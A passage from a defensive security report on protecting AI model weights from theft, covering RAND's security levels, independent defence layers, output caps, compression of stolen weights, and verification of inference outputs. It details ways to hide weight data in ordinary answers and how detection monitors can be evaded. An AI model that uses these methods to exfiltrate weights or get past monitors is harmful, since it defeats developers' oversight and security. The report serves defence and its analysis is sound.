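If a developer has to assume an unknown flaw in the hypervisor, it could just as well assume one in the encryption hardware, the device that limits outgoing data and the locks on the doors. No design would stop an attacker who could defeat every defense, so critics of premise 4 can fairly complain that the assumption then gives no guidance, except perhaps to spend more.

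Even the strong version of the assumption gives the attacker many zero-days, but not one for every component. A developer can also choose components that are less likely to have flaws. Ordinary operating systems and machine-learning frameworks are far too large for anyone to check completely, so RAND wants every connection to the protected area at SL4 to pass through specialised hardware that performs a few simple functions and cannot run arbitrary code.

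At SL5, RAND also calls for formal verification of the most important hardware, which means a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. Such a proof leaves an attacker far fewer places to look for flaws, though it can't rule out a mistake in the specification or tampering in the factory. Some limits are physical, such as a cable's maximum data rate, which doesn't increase when an attacker takes over the server at one end.

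RAND's testing rule also requires testers to attack each independent layer of security separately. A layer is independent if the developer believes it would hold even if every other layer had failed. If one layer fails, RAND counts this as a failure of the system's security, even if the others would have protected the weights. A developer that follows this rule doesn't have to imagine every possible combination of flaws.

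The objection is still partly valid for the numbers. RAND asks for two, four and eight layers at its top three levels but publishes no calculation behind them, and the doubling looks like a rule of thumb. Whether four layers are enough against 50 zero-days depends on which layers the zero-days work against and on whether one flaw can break several layers at once.

### Whether anything can stop a determined state

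Some security practitioners reject the conclusion itself as unattainable. They think nobody can keep a file that people use every day from a state that has made stealing it a priority. The state can combine zero-days with spies, bribery and tampered hardware, and it needs to succeed only once. These critics also expect companies to refuse the hardest measures, adopt a cheaper substitute and call it equivalent.

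RAND concedes much of this. It does not think standard products and practices can defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. In 2024 it judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time, partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist. The International AI Safety Report also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers.

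The effort may still be worthwhile. Even the most capable states can run only a handful of OC5 operations a year. A developer that could stop all lesser attacks would force such a state to use one of these operations on the weights instead of on something else. Thiergart, who wants developers to reach SL5, also considers it worthwhile to make attacks "a lot more expensive".

The same defences also work against weaker attackers. IFP, an American think tank, says in its proposal for a national programme to reach SL5 that AI will increasingly strengthen adversaries with fewer resources. The Zero Energy result makes this easy to believe. A design that does not depend on any one component would help against a small group with a capable AI model, even if it eventually failed against the strongest intelligence services.

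The critics' warning about substitutes is harder to answer. A developer that adopts half of the SL5 measures and announces that its weights are safe from states may train and deploy a more dangerous model than it otherwise would have. Besides improving its security, a developer that believes no defence is good enough could keep its most dangerous models off any connected system, delay training them, or help the public prepare for a theft.

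RAND's experts ranged from those who thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker to those who thought no system was sufficient against OC5. They argued most about measures likely to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture.

People at both extremes can accept the weak version of the assumption. Those who considered SL3 sufficient endorsed a benchmark that RAND built on that version, and those who thought nothing sufficient, if anything, rated attackers as more capable. They disagree about whether the additional defences of SL4 and SL5 are unnecessary, useful or futile. A developer that plans for criminals and insiders can therefore adopt the weak version with fairly broad support, while one that plans for states has to judge the strong version for itself.

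## How many independent layers of defence are enough

A developer that assumes its systems have unknown flaws has to decide how many defences should stand between an attacker and the weights. RAND counts only independent layers, meaning that each should hold even if all the others fail. Two locks that open with the same key therefore count as one layer.

The benchmarks call for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, but leave the choice of layers to the security team. One layer could be a limit on how much data can leave the building, and another could be a trusted execution environment.

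Under RAND's rule, testers attack each layer separately, and one broken layer counts as a failure of the system. A test of the whole system reveals little about the inner layers, because testers who cannot get past the outermost layer never attack the other three. A developer whose outermost layer is good and whose other three are broken would get the same result as a developer with four good layers.

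To test an inner layer alone, testers have to start where an attacker would be after defeating the other layers. At SL4, for example, RAND calls for a team that starts on the server holding the weights and looks for ways to get data out. It also calls for software inside the protected area that repeatedly tries to copy itself and contact a machine on the internet.

The rule gets harder to satisfy as the number of layers grows. If each layer has a 90 per cent chance of passing its test, the chance that all pass is 81 per cent with two layers, 66 per cent with four and 43 per cent with eight. A developer that has promised eight layers should expect some tests to fail and be concerned if none ever do.

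### Counting the zero-days an attacker needs

A defender cannot tell from a list of layers whether an attacker could go around some of them or defeat several with one exploit. Wang, Jajodia and colleagues proposed a measure for this in *k-Zero Day Safety* (2014). For a given asset, k is the smallest number of distinct zero-days an attacker would need to reach it. They count flaws instead of estimating probabilities because they assume nobody can tell which unknown flaws are more likely to exist.

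To calculate k, an analyst lists the machines, the services that other machines can reach, and the connections between them. The list includes connections that a firewall blocks, because a flaw in the firewall could open them. The analyst then assumes that every service has a zero-day, traces each route to the asset and counts the different zero-days along it. The count includes a flaw only once even if the attacker uses it twice, and leaves out known, unpatched flaws. The lowest count for any route is k.

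Wang and colleagues' first example has a web server, an internal machine that the attacker wants to control, and a firewall that blocks outside connections to it. Both machines run SSH, a standard service for remote login. A filter on the web server can let anyone connect to its SSH service or admit only approved addresses.

| Route to the internal machine | Zero-days needed if anyone can connect | Zero-days needed if only approved addresses can |
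|---|---|---|
| Exploit the web service, then SSH on the internal machine | 2 | 2 |
| Exploit the firewall, then SSH on the internal machine | 2 | 2 |
| Exploit SSH on the web server, then the same flaw on the internal machine | 1 | 2, because the attacker must also defeat the filter |
| **k** | **1** | **2** |

With the open setting, k is only 1 even though the attacker has to take over two machines, because both run the same login service. Restricting access raises k to 2, as would using a different login service on one of the machines. An ordinary vulnerability scanner would rate the open and restricted settings as equally secure, since neither has a known flaw.

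The same counting works for a system that holds weights. Suppose an attacker has to get through a gateway, a serving host and a device that limits outgoing data. If the three run entirely different software, k, the number of independent layers, is 3. If the host and the limiting device share an operating-system kernel, and one kernel flaw works against both, k is 2. If the gateway uses that kernel too, k is 1, because the same flaw can get the attacker through all three layers.

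Using a variety of products helps only if the attacker has to defeat all of them. In one of Wang and colleagues' networks, three web servers each offered a way to the target. Giving them different web software did not change k, the minimum number of distinct zero-day exploits needed to reach the target, because the attacker had to compromise only one server. Variety could even make weights less secure. If an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of holding an exploit for any given product, and the chances are independent, running copies of a model on two products instead of one raises the chance of a usable exploit from 10 to 19 per cent.

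Adding a backup server in one position raised k from 2 to 3, because the attacker in that example had to take over both the original and the backup. Adding it in another position lowered k to 1 by opening a shorter route. A backup does not make theft of the weights harder, because a thief needs only one copy, but it can still make theft easier by opening a shorter route.

The measure treats all zero-days as equally likely, although a flaw is much more likely in a large operating system than in a simple device. It accounts for bribed employees only if the analyst assumes that the attacker starts with inside access. If the analyst assumes this for every machine, every network looks hopeless and the measure cannot help in choosing between them.

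Calculating the exact value of k, the smallest number of different zero-days an attacker needs, can take impractically long on a large network. The original method also requires a complete map of the possible attacks, according to *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* by Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues. Checking whether k reaches a small fixed number is much easier, and this check is enough for a developer that wants to know whether its four layers really require four different zero-days.

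### What a larger stock of exploits changes

The value of k does not measure how likely an attacker is to hold the necessary exploits. Suppose there are 100 products and an attacker has exploits for n of them, chosen at random. The developer has m layers, each built on a different one of these products, and the attacker needs an exploit for every layer. The attacker's chance of success is n/100 × (n − 1)/99 × (n − 2)/98 and so on, for m factors.

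| Exploits held (n) | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02% | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 25% | 5.9% | 0.3% |
| 80 | 64% | 40% | 16% |

Two layers almost always stop an attacker with two exploits but fail a quarter of the time against an attacker with 50. This supports RAND's view that more layers are needed against an attacker with many zero-days, but it does not produce the numbers four and eight. The developer would need 12 layers to make an attacker with 50 exploits as unlikely to succeed as an attacker with two exploits is against two layers.

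The row for 80 exploits matters if AI makes zero-days plentiful. Even eight layers would then fail about one time in six, so the developer would do better to build layers less likely to have exploitable flaws, for example by using very simple hardware.

These figures are for a single attacker. If five states each held a separate random stock of 50 exploits, the chance that at least one could defeat four layers would be about 26 per cent. The illustration also understates the risk by choosing exploits at random, since a state that knew which products guarded the weights would search those products first.

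### The floor set by a shared cause

The calculation above assumes that each layer needs its own exploit. Suppose instead that a shared cause defeats every layer at once with probability 0.05, and that otherwise each layer fails independently with probability 0.5. The chance that all m layers fail is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5^m.

| Layers (m) | No shared cause | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
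| 2 | 25% | 29% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 11% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 5.4% |
| 16 | 0.002% | 5.0% |

The risk never falls below 5 per cent, however many layers the developer adds. With eight layers it is 5.4 per cent. Going to 16 would lower it by less than half a percentage point, whereas halving the probability of the shared cause would lower it to 2.9 per cent.

With few layers, adding another reduces the risk more than halving the probability of the shared cause. A developer with four layers would bring the risk down to 8.0 per cent by adding a fifth, compared with 8.6 per cent by halving the shared cause. With five layers, halving the shared cause is better, bringing the risk down to 5.5 per cent, compared with 6.5 per cent for adding a sixth layer. The point where the better choice changes depends entirely on the invented probabilities, but there will be one whenever a shared cause exists.

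### Whether separate designs fail separately

Software engineers have studied a similar problem for decades. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the experimenters ran all 27 on a million random cases.

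Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would be expected to fail on the same case about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This happened 1,255 times, and on two cases eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision of a computer. More than one programmer forgot that three points form a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

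The students' teaching does not seem to explain the common faults, because in the preliminary analysis every one of them affected programs from both universities. One explanation Knight and Leveson suggest is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They caution that they studied only one problem, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines.

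*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. Forty-eight programs passed the entry test. Two or more of them failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. These shared failures occurred across programming languages and AI vendors, and many came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. A developer that has different AI models write its different layers should not assume that the layers will fail independently.

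Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in groups of three and took a majority vote, the average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 to 131. But if the programs had failed independently, the average would have been less than one, so a risk estimate that assumed independence would have been too low by a factor of nearly 300.

Shared failures are more dangerous under attack than they were in these experiments, because an attacker searches for the unusual inputs that break two programs at once, which random tests rarely include.

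Layers of security may share fewer flaws than the experimental programs did. Those programs all did the same job, while a login check and a limit on outgoing data do different jobs, so their designers have fewer opportunities to make the same mistake. The results apply most directly to a developer that buys firewalls from two vendors and counts them as two layers.

Evidence from operating systems is more encouraging. Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, studied published flaws in 11 operating systems over 18 years. Several combinations of systems had few flaws in common, so choosing systems carefully could avoid most of the overlap. They warn that the public database they used cannot support definitive conclusions. Their data are also more than a decade old and leave out any flaw that an intelligence service had found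 and kept secret.

That research is about services that run as several copies and keep working if a few fail. *Diverse Intrusion-tolerant Systems* (Henriques, Bessani and Neves) explains that such a service depends on its copies failing independently, because one exploit that works on many copies could compromise much of the service. Running the copies on different operating systems protects the service's integrity and availability. To protect the confidentiality of weights, the developer has to place the different systems one behind another, so that an attacker needs an exploit for each.

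### Shared causes at an AI developer

Shared causes are easy to overlook because they rarely appear on a diagram of the layers. These are some that an AI developer is likely to have:

| Shared cause | What could fail together | A way to separate the layers |
|---|---|---|
| One identity provider, the system that handles staff logins | Access to storage, approval of key releases, and control of the monitoring software | Separate accounts and login hardware for the innermost layers |
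| One operating-system kernel | The serving host, the gateway and any software that limits outgoing data | A different system, or hardware that runs no general-purpose software, for at least one layer |
| One GPU vendor | The driver, the separation between programs on the chip, and the chip's trusted execution environment | At least one layer outside the GPU |
| One administrator | Every layer that this person can reconfigure | Different administrators for different layers, with two people approving each change |
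| One update system | Every machine that installs its updates | Separate update channels and a delay between layers |

Some of these shared causes exist for good reasons. RAND recommends single sign-on, in which staff use one login for many systems, as early as SL1. A company can monitor one well-run login system more easily than a dozen neglected ones, and it can cut off a departing employee everywhere at once. But an intruder who controls the login system can get into every system that relies on it. A sensible compromise is to keep single sign-on for ordinary work and exclude it from the layers closest to the weights.

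The GPU vendor is harder to deal with. Few companies make suitable chips, and buying from two of them could give an attacker a choice of targets if both companies' chips hold the weights. RAND wants developers to audit the source code of all hardware at SL4, and in 2024 it described GPUs and network cards as a particularly large gap.

A mistaken belief can also be a shared cause of failure. If the same small team designs all the layers, a misunderstanding about how the chips handle memory could weaken several of them. The developer could give one layer to a separate team, although Knight and Leveson's results suggest that this would reduce the problem without removing it.

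Knight and Leveson recommend learning from hardware designers, who look for causes that could defeat several components and then change the design, rather than relying on chance to make their backups independent. Even so, an aircraft crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a system triplicated for safety. A developer could similarly list its components, suppliers and staff and count how many layers would fail if an attacker controlled each one. If any count is above one, the developer has overestimated how many independent layers it has.

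### The basis for two, four and eight

RAND arrived at its numbers by consulting experts repeatedly, which it describes as adaptation "rather than a strict formulaic process". It expects its benchmarks to need corrections and does not present them as a standard. The experts' disagreement about the higher security levels also applies to the number of layers. The SL3 benchmark calls for two layers, so anyone who thinks it would stop every attacker must also think two are enough.

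A count of layers does not measure how strong each one is. Three independent layers that each fail 10 per cent of the time have a 0.1 per cent chance of all failing, while eight independent layers that each fail half the time have a 0.4 per cent chance. RAND asks for stronger layers at higher levels, for instance by moving important limits from software into hardware. But a company that advertised "eight independent layers" without saying how strong they were would tell outsiders very little about its security.

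Additional layers can also introduce new risks. Knight and Leveson mention that redundancy can make a system less reliable because it adds components that may fail. In security, the risk depends largely on what the new layer can access. A filter that only discards suspicious traffic adds little danger if it fails. A monitoring tool that can read the serving host's memory is more dangerous, because an attacker who takes it over may get the weights directly. This is a realistic concern because attackers often exploit zero-days in security products.

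Security staff can use a fixed number of layers to resist pressure to remove a defence that looks redundant, and an auditor can ask to see each layer's test results. Without a number, a developer could describe almost any design as defence in depth. RAND's figures are reasonable minimums for these purposes if the developer doesn't treat reaching them as proof that the weights are safe.

Only testing could replace the invented probabilities in the illustrations above with measured ones. Developers would need to record how often skilled testers broke each layer alone, and how often one flaw broke two or more. RAND's rule already requires testing each layer separately. Publishing the results for each layer would help attackers, but several developers could share them in confidence with a body such as the UK AI Security Institute, which could then publish combined rates.

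## Limiting how much data can leave

A password or encryption key fits into a single message, so a defender has to keep intruders away from it altogether. But model weights fill terabytes, which an intruder still has to move out after taking over the server. If the only cable leaving the building can carry 10 gigabytes a year, the intruder can take at most that much over the network each year, whatever exploits they hold.

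*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes how a developer might enforce such a limit. The data centre would have one entrance and thick concrete walls. Its outgoing cables would be physically unable to carry the weights out quickly, and splitters in the optical fibre would feed several separate monitors. Each monitor only has to count the data passing through, so a developer could build one from scratch, using parts from an unusual manufacturer in case the usual hardware has a backdoor.

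The essay's author, who is not a security expert, thought there was about a 25 per cent chance that caps on outgoing data could cheaply force attackers to resort to physical theft. He thought there was about a 60 per cent chance that the caps would be a useful line of defence even without strong guarantees.

A cap has to apply to the total amount of data sent, not to each transfer, because attackers routinely split up what they steal. The *Data Transfer Size Limits* entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, lists a group that divided its archives to get past a 5 MB limit and malware that can send data 27 characters at a time.

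### RAND's three permitted interfaces

From SL3 upwards, RAND recommends that even authorised staff should not be able to read the weights directly, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. Staff would have to use one of three kinds of interface, or an alternative that the security team considers equally strong.

The first offers only restricted functions, which the security team has certified as hard to abuse. Customers can send text and get text back. Researchers who fine-tune a model can pass data forward through it and corrections backward, without seeing the numbers in between. The team has to check whether repeated calls to a function could leak the weights, as well as whether a single call could copy the file. If a function returns even one weight, a program could call it a trillion times and copy a large model.

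The second interface lets researchers run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, but limits how much output they can receive. RAND suggests keeping the total output per year below 1 per cent of the size of the weights, and giving this access to at most 100 people.

The third is an isolated network. Up to 50 engineers can do whatever they want with the weights, in a room where the computers have no outside connections and nobody may bring electronic devices in or out. This suits the most flexible work but is expensive and hard to expand. It also depends on searching people well, which RAND expects to become more difficult.

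At SL3, the cap covers only the second interface, and software can enforce it. At SL4, hardware has to limit all data that leaves the protected area over a network, including answers to customers. RAND suggests an annual limit of 5 per cent of the size of the weights, but says that setting the threshold more accurately needs further research.

For a 1 TB model, 5 per cent a year is about 13 kilobits per second, slower than a dial-up modem of the 1990s. RAND mentions cables with limited bandwidth, but an ordinary cable would be far too fast. Even at 10 megabits per second, the speed of early office networks, copying 1 TB takes only about nine days. The developer would need a purpose-built device to slow the connection down.

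### The arithmetic for a 1 TB model

A thief may not need the whole terabyte. RAND points out that models often still perform decently with 4 bits per weight, a quarter of the usual 16. Many large models are also divided into "experts", only some of which process each token, and RAND thinks a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. Together, these reductions would shrink 1 TB to about 63 GB. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the file's size, or 100 GB here.

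| Limit in RAND's benchmarks | Data out per year | Time to copy 1 TB | Time to copy 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server at 400 KB an hour (SL3) | 3.5 GB | 285 years | 29 years |
| 1% of a 1 TB model per year (SL3) | 10 GB | 100 years | 10 years |
| 5% of a 1 TB model per year (SL4) | 50 GB | 20 years | 2 years |
| 50 accounts at 1 GB a month each (SL3) | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |
| 50 GB a month (SL5) | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |

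A percentage cap therefore protects much less than it seems to if the developer calculates it from the full file size. A cap of 1 per cent of the useful size would allow only 1 GB a year, and the theft would again take a century.

RAND's examples are inconsistent. The server that returns 400 KB an hour stays well within the 1 per cent rule. (RAND describes this rate as about 100 bits per second, but it is about 111 bytes, or nearly 900 bits, per second.) RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher 1 GB a month and limiting the number of accounts to, for example, 50. Together, those accounts could take out 600 GB a year, 60 times what the rule allows for a 1 TB model.

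One researcher using a full quota would need more than eight years to remove 100 GB, but an intruder who controls all 50 accounts would need two months. RAND's argument that even several researchers using their full quotas would need too long to steal a model therefore does not hold for such an intruder. To keep the total at 10 GB a year, the developer would have to limit each account to about 17 MB a month.

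The SL5 allowance of 50 GB a month has a similar problem. It covers everything that leaves a completely isolated network, including discs and paper, and the annual total of 600 GB is 5 per cent of the weights only for a 12 TB model. SL5 includes all the SL4 measures, so the SL4 limit of 5 per cent a year would still apply to network cables. For a 1 TB model, most of the 600 GB would have to leave on discs, which need approval from several people and may each hold at most a hundredth of the weights. A fixed allowance becomes stricter as models grow, but a developer with a smaller model should not copy the number.

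### Air-gapped networks and weight enclaves

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues puts two boundaries around the weights. The outer one is an air gap, meaning the developer's most sensitive network has no connection to any outside network. This network can still include offices and data centres in different cities, joined by encrypted links. Each link has two encryption devices from different suppliers in case one has a flaw.

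This air-gapped network contains weight enclaves, which hold the most sensitive models and every system that needs direct access to them for training, inference, fine-tuning or interpretability research. The enclaves run only code that the developer has tested and signed. Hardware restricts how much data can leave an enclave, even to the rest of the network, so an intruder who takes over a researcher's workstation outside the enclave can still extract only a limited amount.

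The draft leaves each developer to calculate a limit from the size of its models and its threat model, and sets no percentage itself. It assumes that the models are much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary, and calls for other controls where they are not. Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to save bandwidth. An enclave could discard a model's written reasoning and send out only the answer, or the model could write a high-level plan for an experiment for a weaker model outside to carry out.

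The cap would most hinder training spread over several sites. Each enclave has to fit inside one facility, and the developer may not connect two enclaves directly by network. Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. Sites that train a model together normally keep exchanging gradients, which are the corrections to the weights, and a full set is roughly as large as the model. One exchange of 1 TB would take 20 years under a cap of 50 GB a year.

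Thiergart and colleagues suggest a speculative workaround in which the sites do reinforcement learning separately and exchange gradients once a day by courier. They concede that distributed training may be infeasible under the rule, and they leave open whether long-distance links can ever be secure enough to relax it. The rule would have little effect on a developer with enough power and chips on one site, but a developer that has planned its next training run across several campuses would have to redesign that run.

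The air-gapped network has no public-facing parts, so a developer cannot use it to sell access to a model. It suits companies that use their best models internally, which are the kind the draft is mainly about.

### How small a stolen copy can be

Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run, so the compressed version has to work straight away. A thief can accept a damaged copy and pay for further training to repair it later. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how much smaller this makes the file. They compressed two small open-weight models, retrained them briefly and measured their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

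| Model | Compression | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | None | 56.5 |
| | 8 times | 55.5 |
| | 14 times | 54.9 |
| | 28 times | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | None | 70.5 |
| | 5 times | 65.5 |
| | 7 times | 61.2 |
| | 11 times | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost less than two points at 14 times compression, after retraining on about 0.01 per cent as much text as its original training. The larger model did much worse, though it got only a twentieth as much retraining. Brown and colleagues also suggest that a 70-billion-weight Llama model might compress 160 times. They based that figure on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, because they lacked the resources to evaluate the model fully. A developer could reasonably treat 14 times compression as demonstrated on one small model, and the 160-times estimate as a reason to worry that RAND's factor of ten may be too low.

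The estimates of theft time assume an attacker who already controls an inference server and can read the weights, but cannot enter the building. The developer inspects all outgoing traffic, so the attacker has to hide the stolen data inside ordinary answers sent to accounts the attacker controls. The time needed is the compressed size of the model divided by the amount of hidden data those accounts receive each day.

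Brown and colleagues assume a model of 1.8 trillion weights, or 3.6 TB. The attacker controls 200,000 of 100 million daily users, uses a tenth of each answer for hidden data and compresses the weights 32 times. Each day, the developer has a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing. These assumptions give the following results:

| What each user receives per day | Time without compression | Chance of success | Time with compression | Chance of success |
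|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 0.2% | 6 months | 83% |
| Text and one image | 4 months | 89% | 4 days | 99.6% |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 99% | 4 hours | Over 99.9% |

One image a day makes each user's traffic 51 times larger, which helps the attacker even more than the compression does. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest generating images and speech on separate servers, so that only text has to leave the servers that hold the language model's weights.

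The estimates probably overstate the faster attacks' chances of success. They assume a constant daily chance of detection, although an attacker who moves more data should be easier to notice. They also ignore the computation needed to compress the weights on a server that the developer is watching.

If 32 times compression worked on a frontier model, a 1 TB file would shrink to about 31 GB. Stealing it would then take about three years if output were capped at 1 per cent of the original file size per year, and seven and a half months if the cap were 5 per cent. To make theft take ten years, a developer would have to limit output to about 3 GB a year, or 0.3 per cent of the original file size.

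Brown and colleagues also tested three ways of changing the weights. The first, training a model to resist compression, made it only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. The second regularly rearranges the weights without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. An attacker can largely undo this. The researchers recovered a working layer with few resources, though recovering a whole model seemed much harder.

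The third defence, a hidden watermark that records when and where a copy was in use, did best. Adding it to a layer took a tenth of a second, and it survived fine-tuning, although nobody deliberately tried to remove it. A watermark could help a developer find the server the model leaked from and sue a company that sold the stolen copy, but it would do little against an intelligence service that ran its copy in private.

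### Why public inference is the hard case

A research enclave can work under a tight cap because most of its data never needs to leave, but a public service has to send data to its users. In the text-only scenario above, 100 million users together receive about 3 TB a day, nearly the size of the 3.6 TB model. A cap of 5 per cent of the model's size per year would allow 180 GB, which the service would send in less than an hour and a half.

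Real traffic is on a similar scale. OpenAI (2025) announced that its API was processing 6 billion tokens a minute, a figure that covers several models and combines customers' prompts with the answers. If a tenth of the tokens were answers, at about two bytes each, the answers would total roughly 630 TB a year.

Redwood Research expected a better ratio of output to model size for a developer's most capable model, reasoning that a company with enormous demand for one model would do better to spend more on training its successor. The essay imagines a future 100 TB model that writes a short book for every person on Earth. Those books would total 800 trillion tokens. At a tenth of a bit per token, they would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the model's size.

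To compress answers that much, the developer would put a copy of a weaker model, one whose theft it could accept, on each side of the boundary. The inner server would send only the information needed to correct the weaker model's predictions. In an experiment with small models, Redwood Research compressed answers to less than one bit per token, but thought that reaching a tenth of a bit was unlikely without further measures. At one bit per token, the books would fill 100 TB, as much as the model itself.

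*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent measurements. Adapting the compressing model to the topic of each conversation shrank chatbot text to 9 per cent of its original size, compared with 18 per cent for an unadapted model. Anthropic's Claude Opus was also asked to rewrite its solutions to competition mathematics problems briefly, and compressing the rewritten solutions brought them down to between 3 and 4 per cent of the original size. Even at 3 per cent, 630 TB of answers a year would come to 19 TB.

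Their most extreme method sends only ten bits across the boundary. Claude Haiku, a weaker model, drafts an answer outside the boundary and asks Opus, which runs inside it, ten yes-or-no questions. Haiku then uses the answers to revise its draft. Of the problems that Haiku had failed but a stronger model could solve, this method solved 23 to 72 per cent on the easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 per cent on the harder ones.

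Much of the improvement came from Haiku checking its own work. On one set of school mathematics problems, it recovered 19 per cent when it answered its own questions and 23 per cent when Opus answered them. Opus could also consult the correct answers, which would not be available for a real customer's questions. Nobody has tested the method on open-ended writing or advice. The method might suit a very dangerous model that answers a few technical questions, but it could not replace an ordinary chatbot.

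If a service sends out more data than the model contains, an attacker could steal the weights slowly by hiding small pieces of them in normal traffic. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* imagined stealing a 0.64 TB model by hiding 128 bytes in each user's session. This would take about 40 years with 10 million sessions a month, but about five months with a billion. The developer of a busy public service therefore also has to reduce how much data an attacker can hide in each answer.

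### Checking that outputs came from the model

A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can work out which token an honest server should have chosen. To hide data in an answer, an attacker has to choose some different tokens.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose a defence in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. The gateway logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server re-runs a random sample and flags tokens that an uncompromised server would have been unlikely to choose. Checking an answer takes less compute than generating it because the server can process all the tokens at once instead of one by one.

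Honest servers occasionally produce different tokens from the same input, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on their workload. An attacker can hide data among these mismatches. On a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues cut the share of output that could carry hidden data to less than 0.5 per cent, while wrongly flagging fewer than 1 per cent of honest tokens. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model from a service that sends out 1 TB a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

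Compressing the weights 32-fold would undo much of this gain, shortening the theft from 200 days to about six. But this assumes the attacker can read every answer the service sends. In Brown and colleagues' text-only scenario, where the attacker receives only 0.2 per cent of the traffic, cutting the hidden share from 10 per cent to 0.5 per cent would lengthen the theft from six months to about ten years. Verification therefore works best when the developer also makes it hard to open thousands of fake accounts.

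The method works only if the attacker cannot compromise the checking server, alter the logs, predict which answers will be checked, or use a side channel such as the timing of messages. Since the checking server does not have to be fast, a developer can run it on isolated hardware with different software from the server it checks, which makes it less likely that one zero-day would compromise both.

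*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), a follow-up study, found a serious weakness in the detection rule. It simulated a monitor that raised an alarm at the first token the rule classed as dangerous. The monitor gave false alarms on nearly every stream of honest answers and missed every attack by someone who did not know the seed. The earlier paper had left open how to combine evidence from many tokens, so this was only one way of applying its rule. Warr, who works at Anthropic, co-wrote both papers.

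The new test adds up evidence over whole answers and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 per cent, as long as the prompts and the serving system stay as they were during calibration. On all four models tested, it caught every attack without the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers.

An attacker who knows the seed can avoid detection for longer by changing a token only where the two best choices are almost tied. On two models, the test reliably detected this once the attacker leaked about 0.03 bits per token. On a third, it almost never detected it within 250 answers, and on the fourth it never did, even at the highest leak rates tried.

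At 0.03 bits per token, a 32-byte encryption key would fit into about 8,500 tokens, or a few long answers. Output caps have the same weakness, since an allowance of 50 GB a year has room for more than a billion such keys. A thief who has the key and an encrypted backup from somewhere else never has to move the weights past the cap. Developers should therefore keep encrypted copies behind the cap as well, and make sure the serving host never handles a key that decrypts them.

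### The dispute over caps

RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about limiting output. Some called it an incredibly useful tool that would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought it was ineffective and would severely harm that work.

The evidence supports the first group for training clusters and research enclaves, where little data has to leave, although researchers would need new tools that use data sparingly and warn them before they exhaust a quota. It supports the second group for large public services, especially those that send images or speech. If an attacker could use the whole data cap, any cap loose enough to serve the customers would let the weights out within days or weeks.

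Caps also do not prevent some attacks, including distillation. An intruder who controls the servers could still run the model on them, without its safeguards, until someone noticed. Redwood Research considers this less harmful than theft because the developer can stop it.

A developer can settle much of the dispute for its own systems by measuring how much data leaves each one in a normal year and comparing that with the size of the smallest useful copy of the model. If the output is a few per cent of that size, a hardware cap interferes little with normal use. If the output is hundreds of times larger than the copy, the developer can still remove the connection's spare capacity. An attacker can then no longer copy the weights over an idle connection in half an hour, and has to hide them in answers that customers read and a checking server may recompute.

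## Protecting weights while a model is running

A cap on outgoing data slows down an intruder who can already read the weights. Confidential computing is meant to keep the weights unreadable even to an intruder who has taken over the server running the model. The weights are readable only inside a trusted execution environment, which blocks access by the server's operating system and administrators.

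The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that the next step in securing weights was to protect them while a model is running. In mid-2024, this was feasible in the near term but not ready for production. Two years later, Gekker and colleagues still saw a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems, although Microsoft and OpenAI were working to close it on Azure, as were Amazon and Anthropic on AWS.

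### From the factory to an answer

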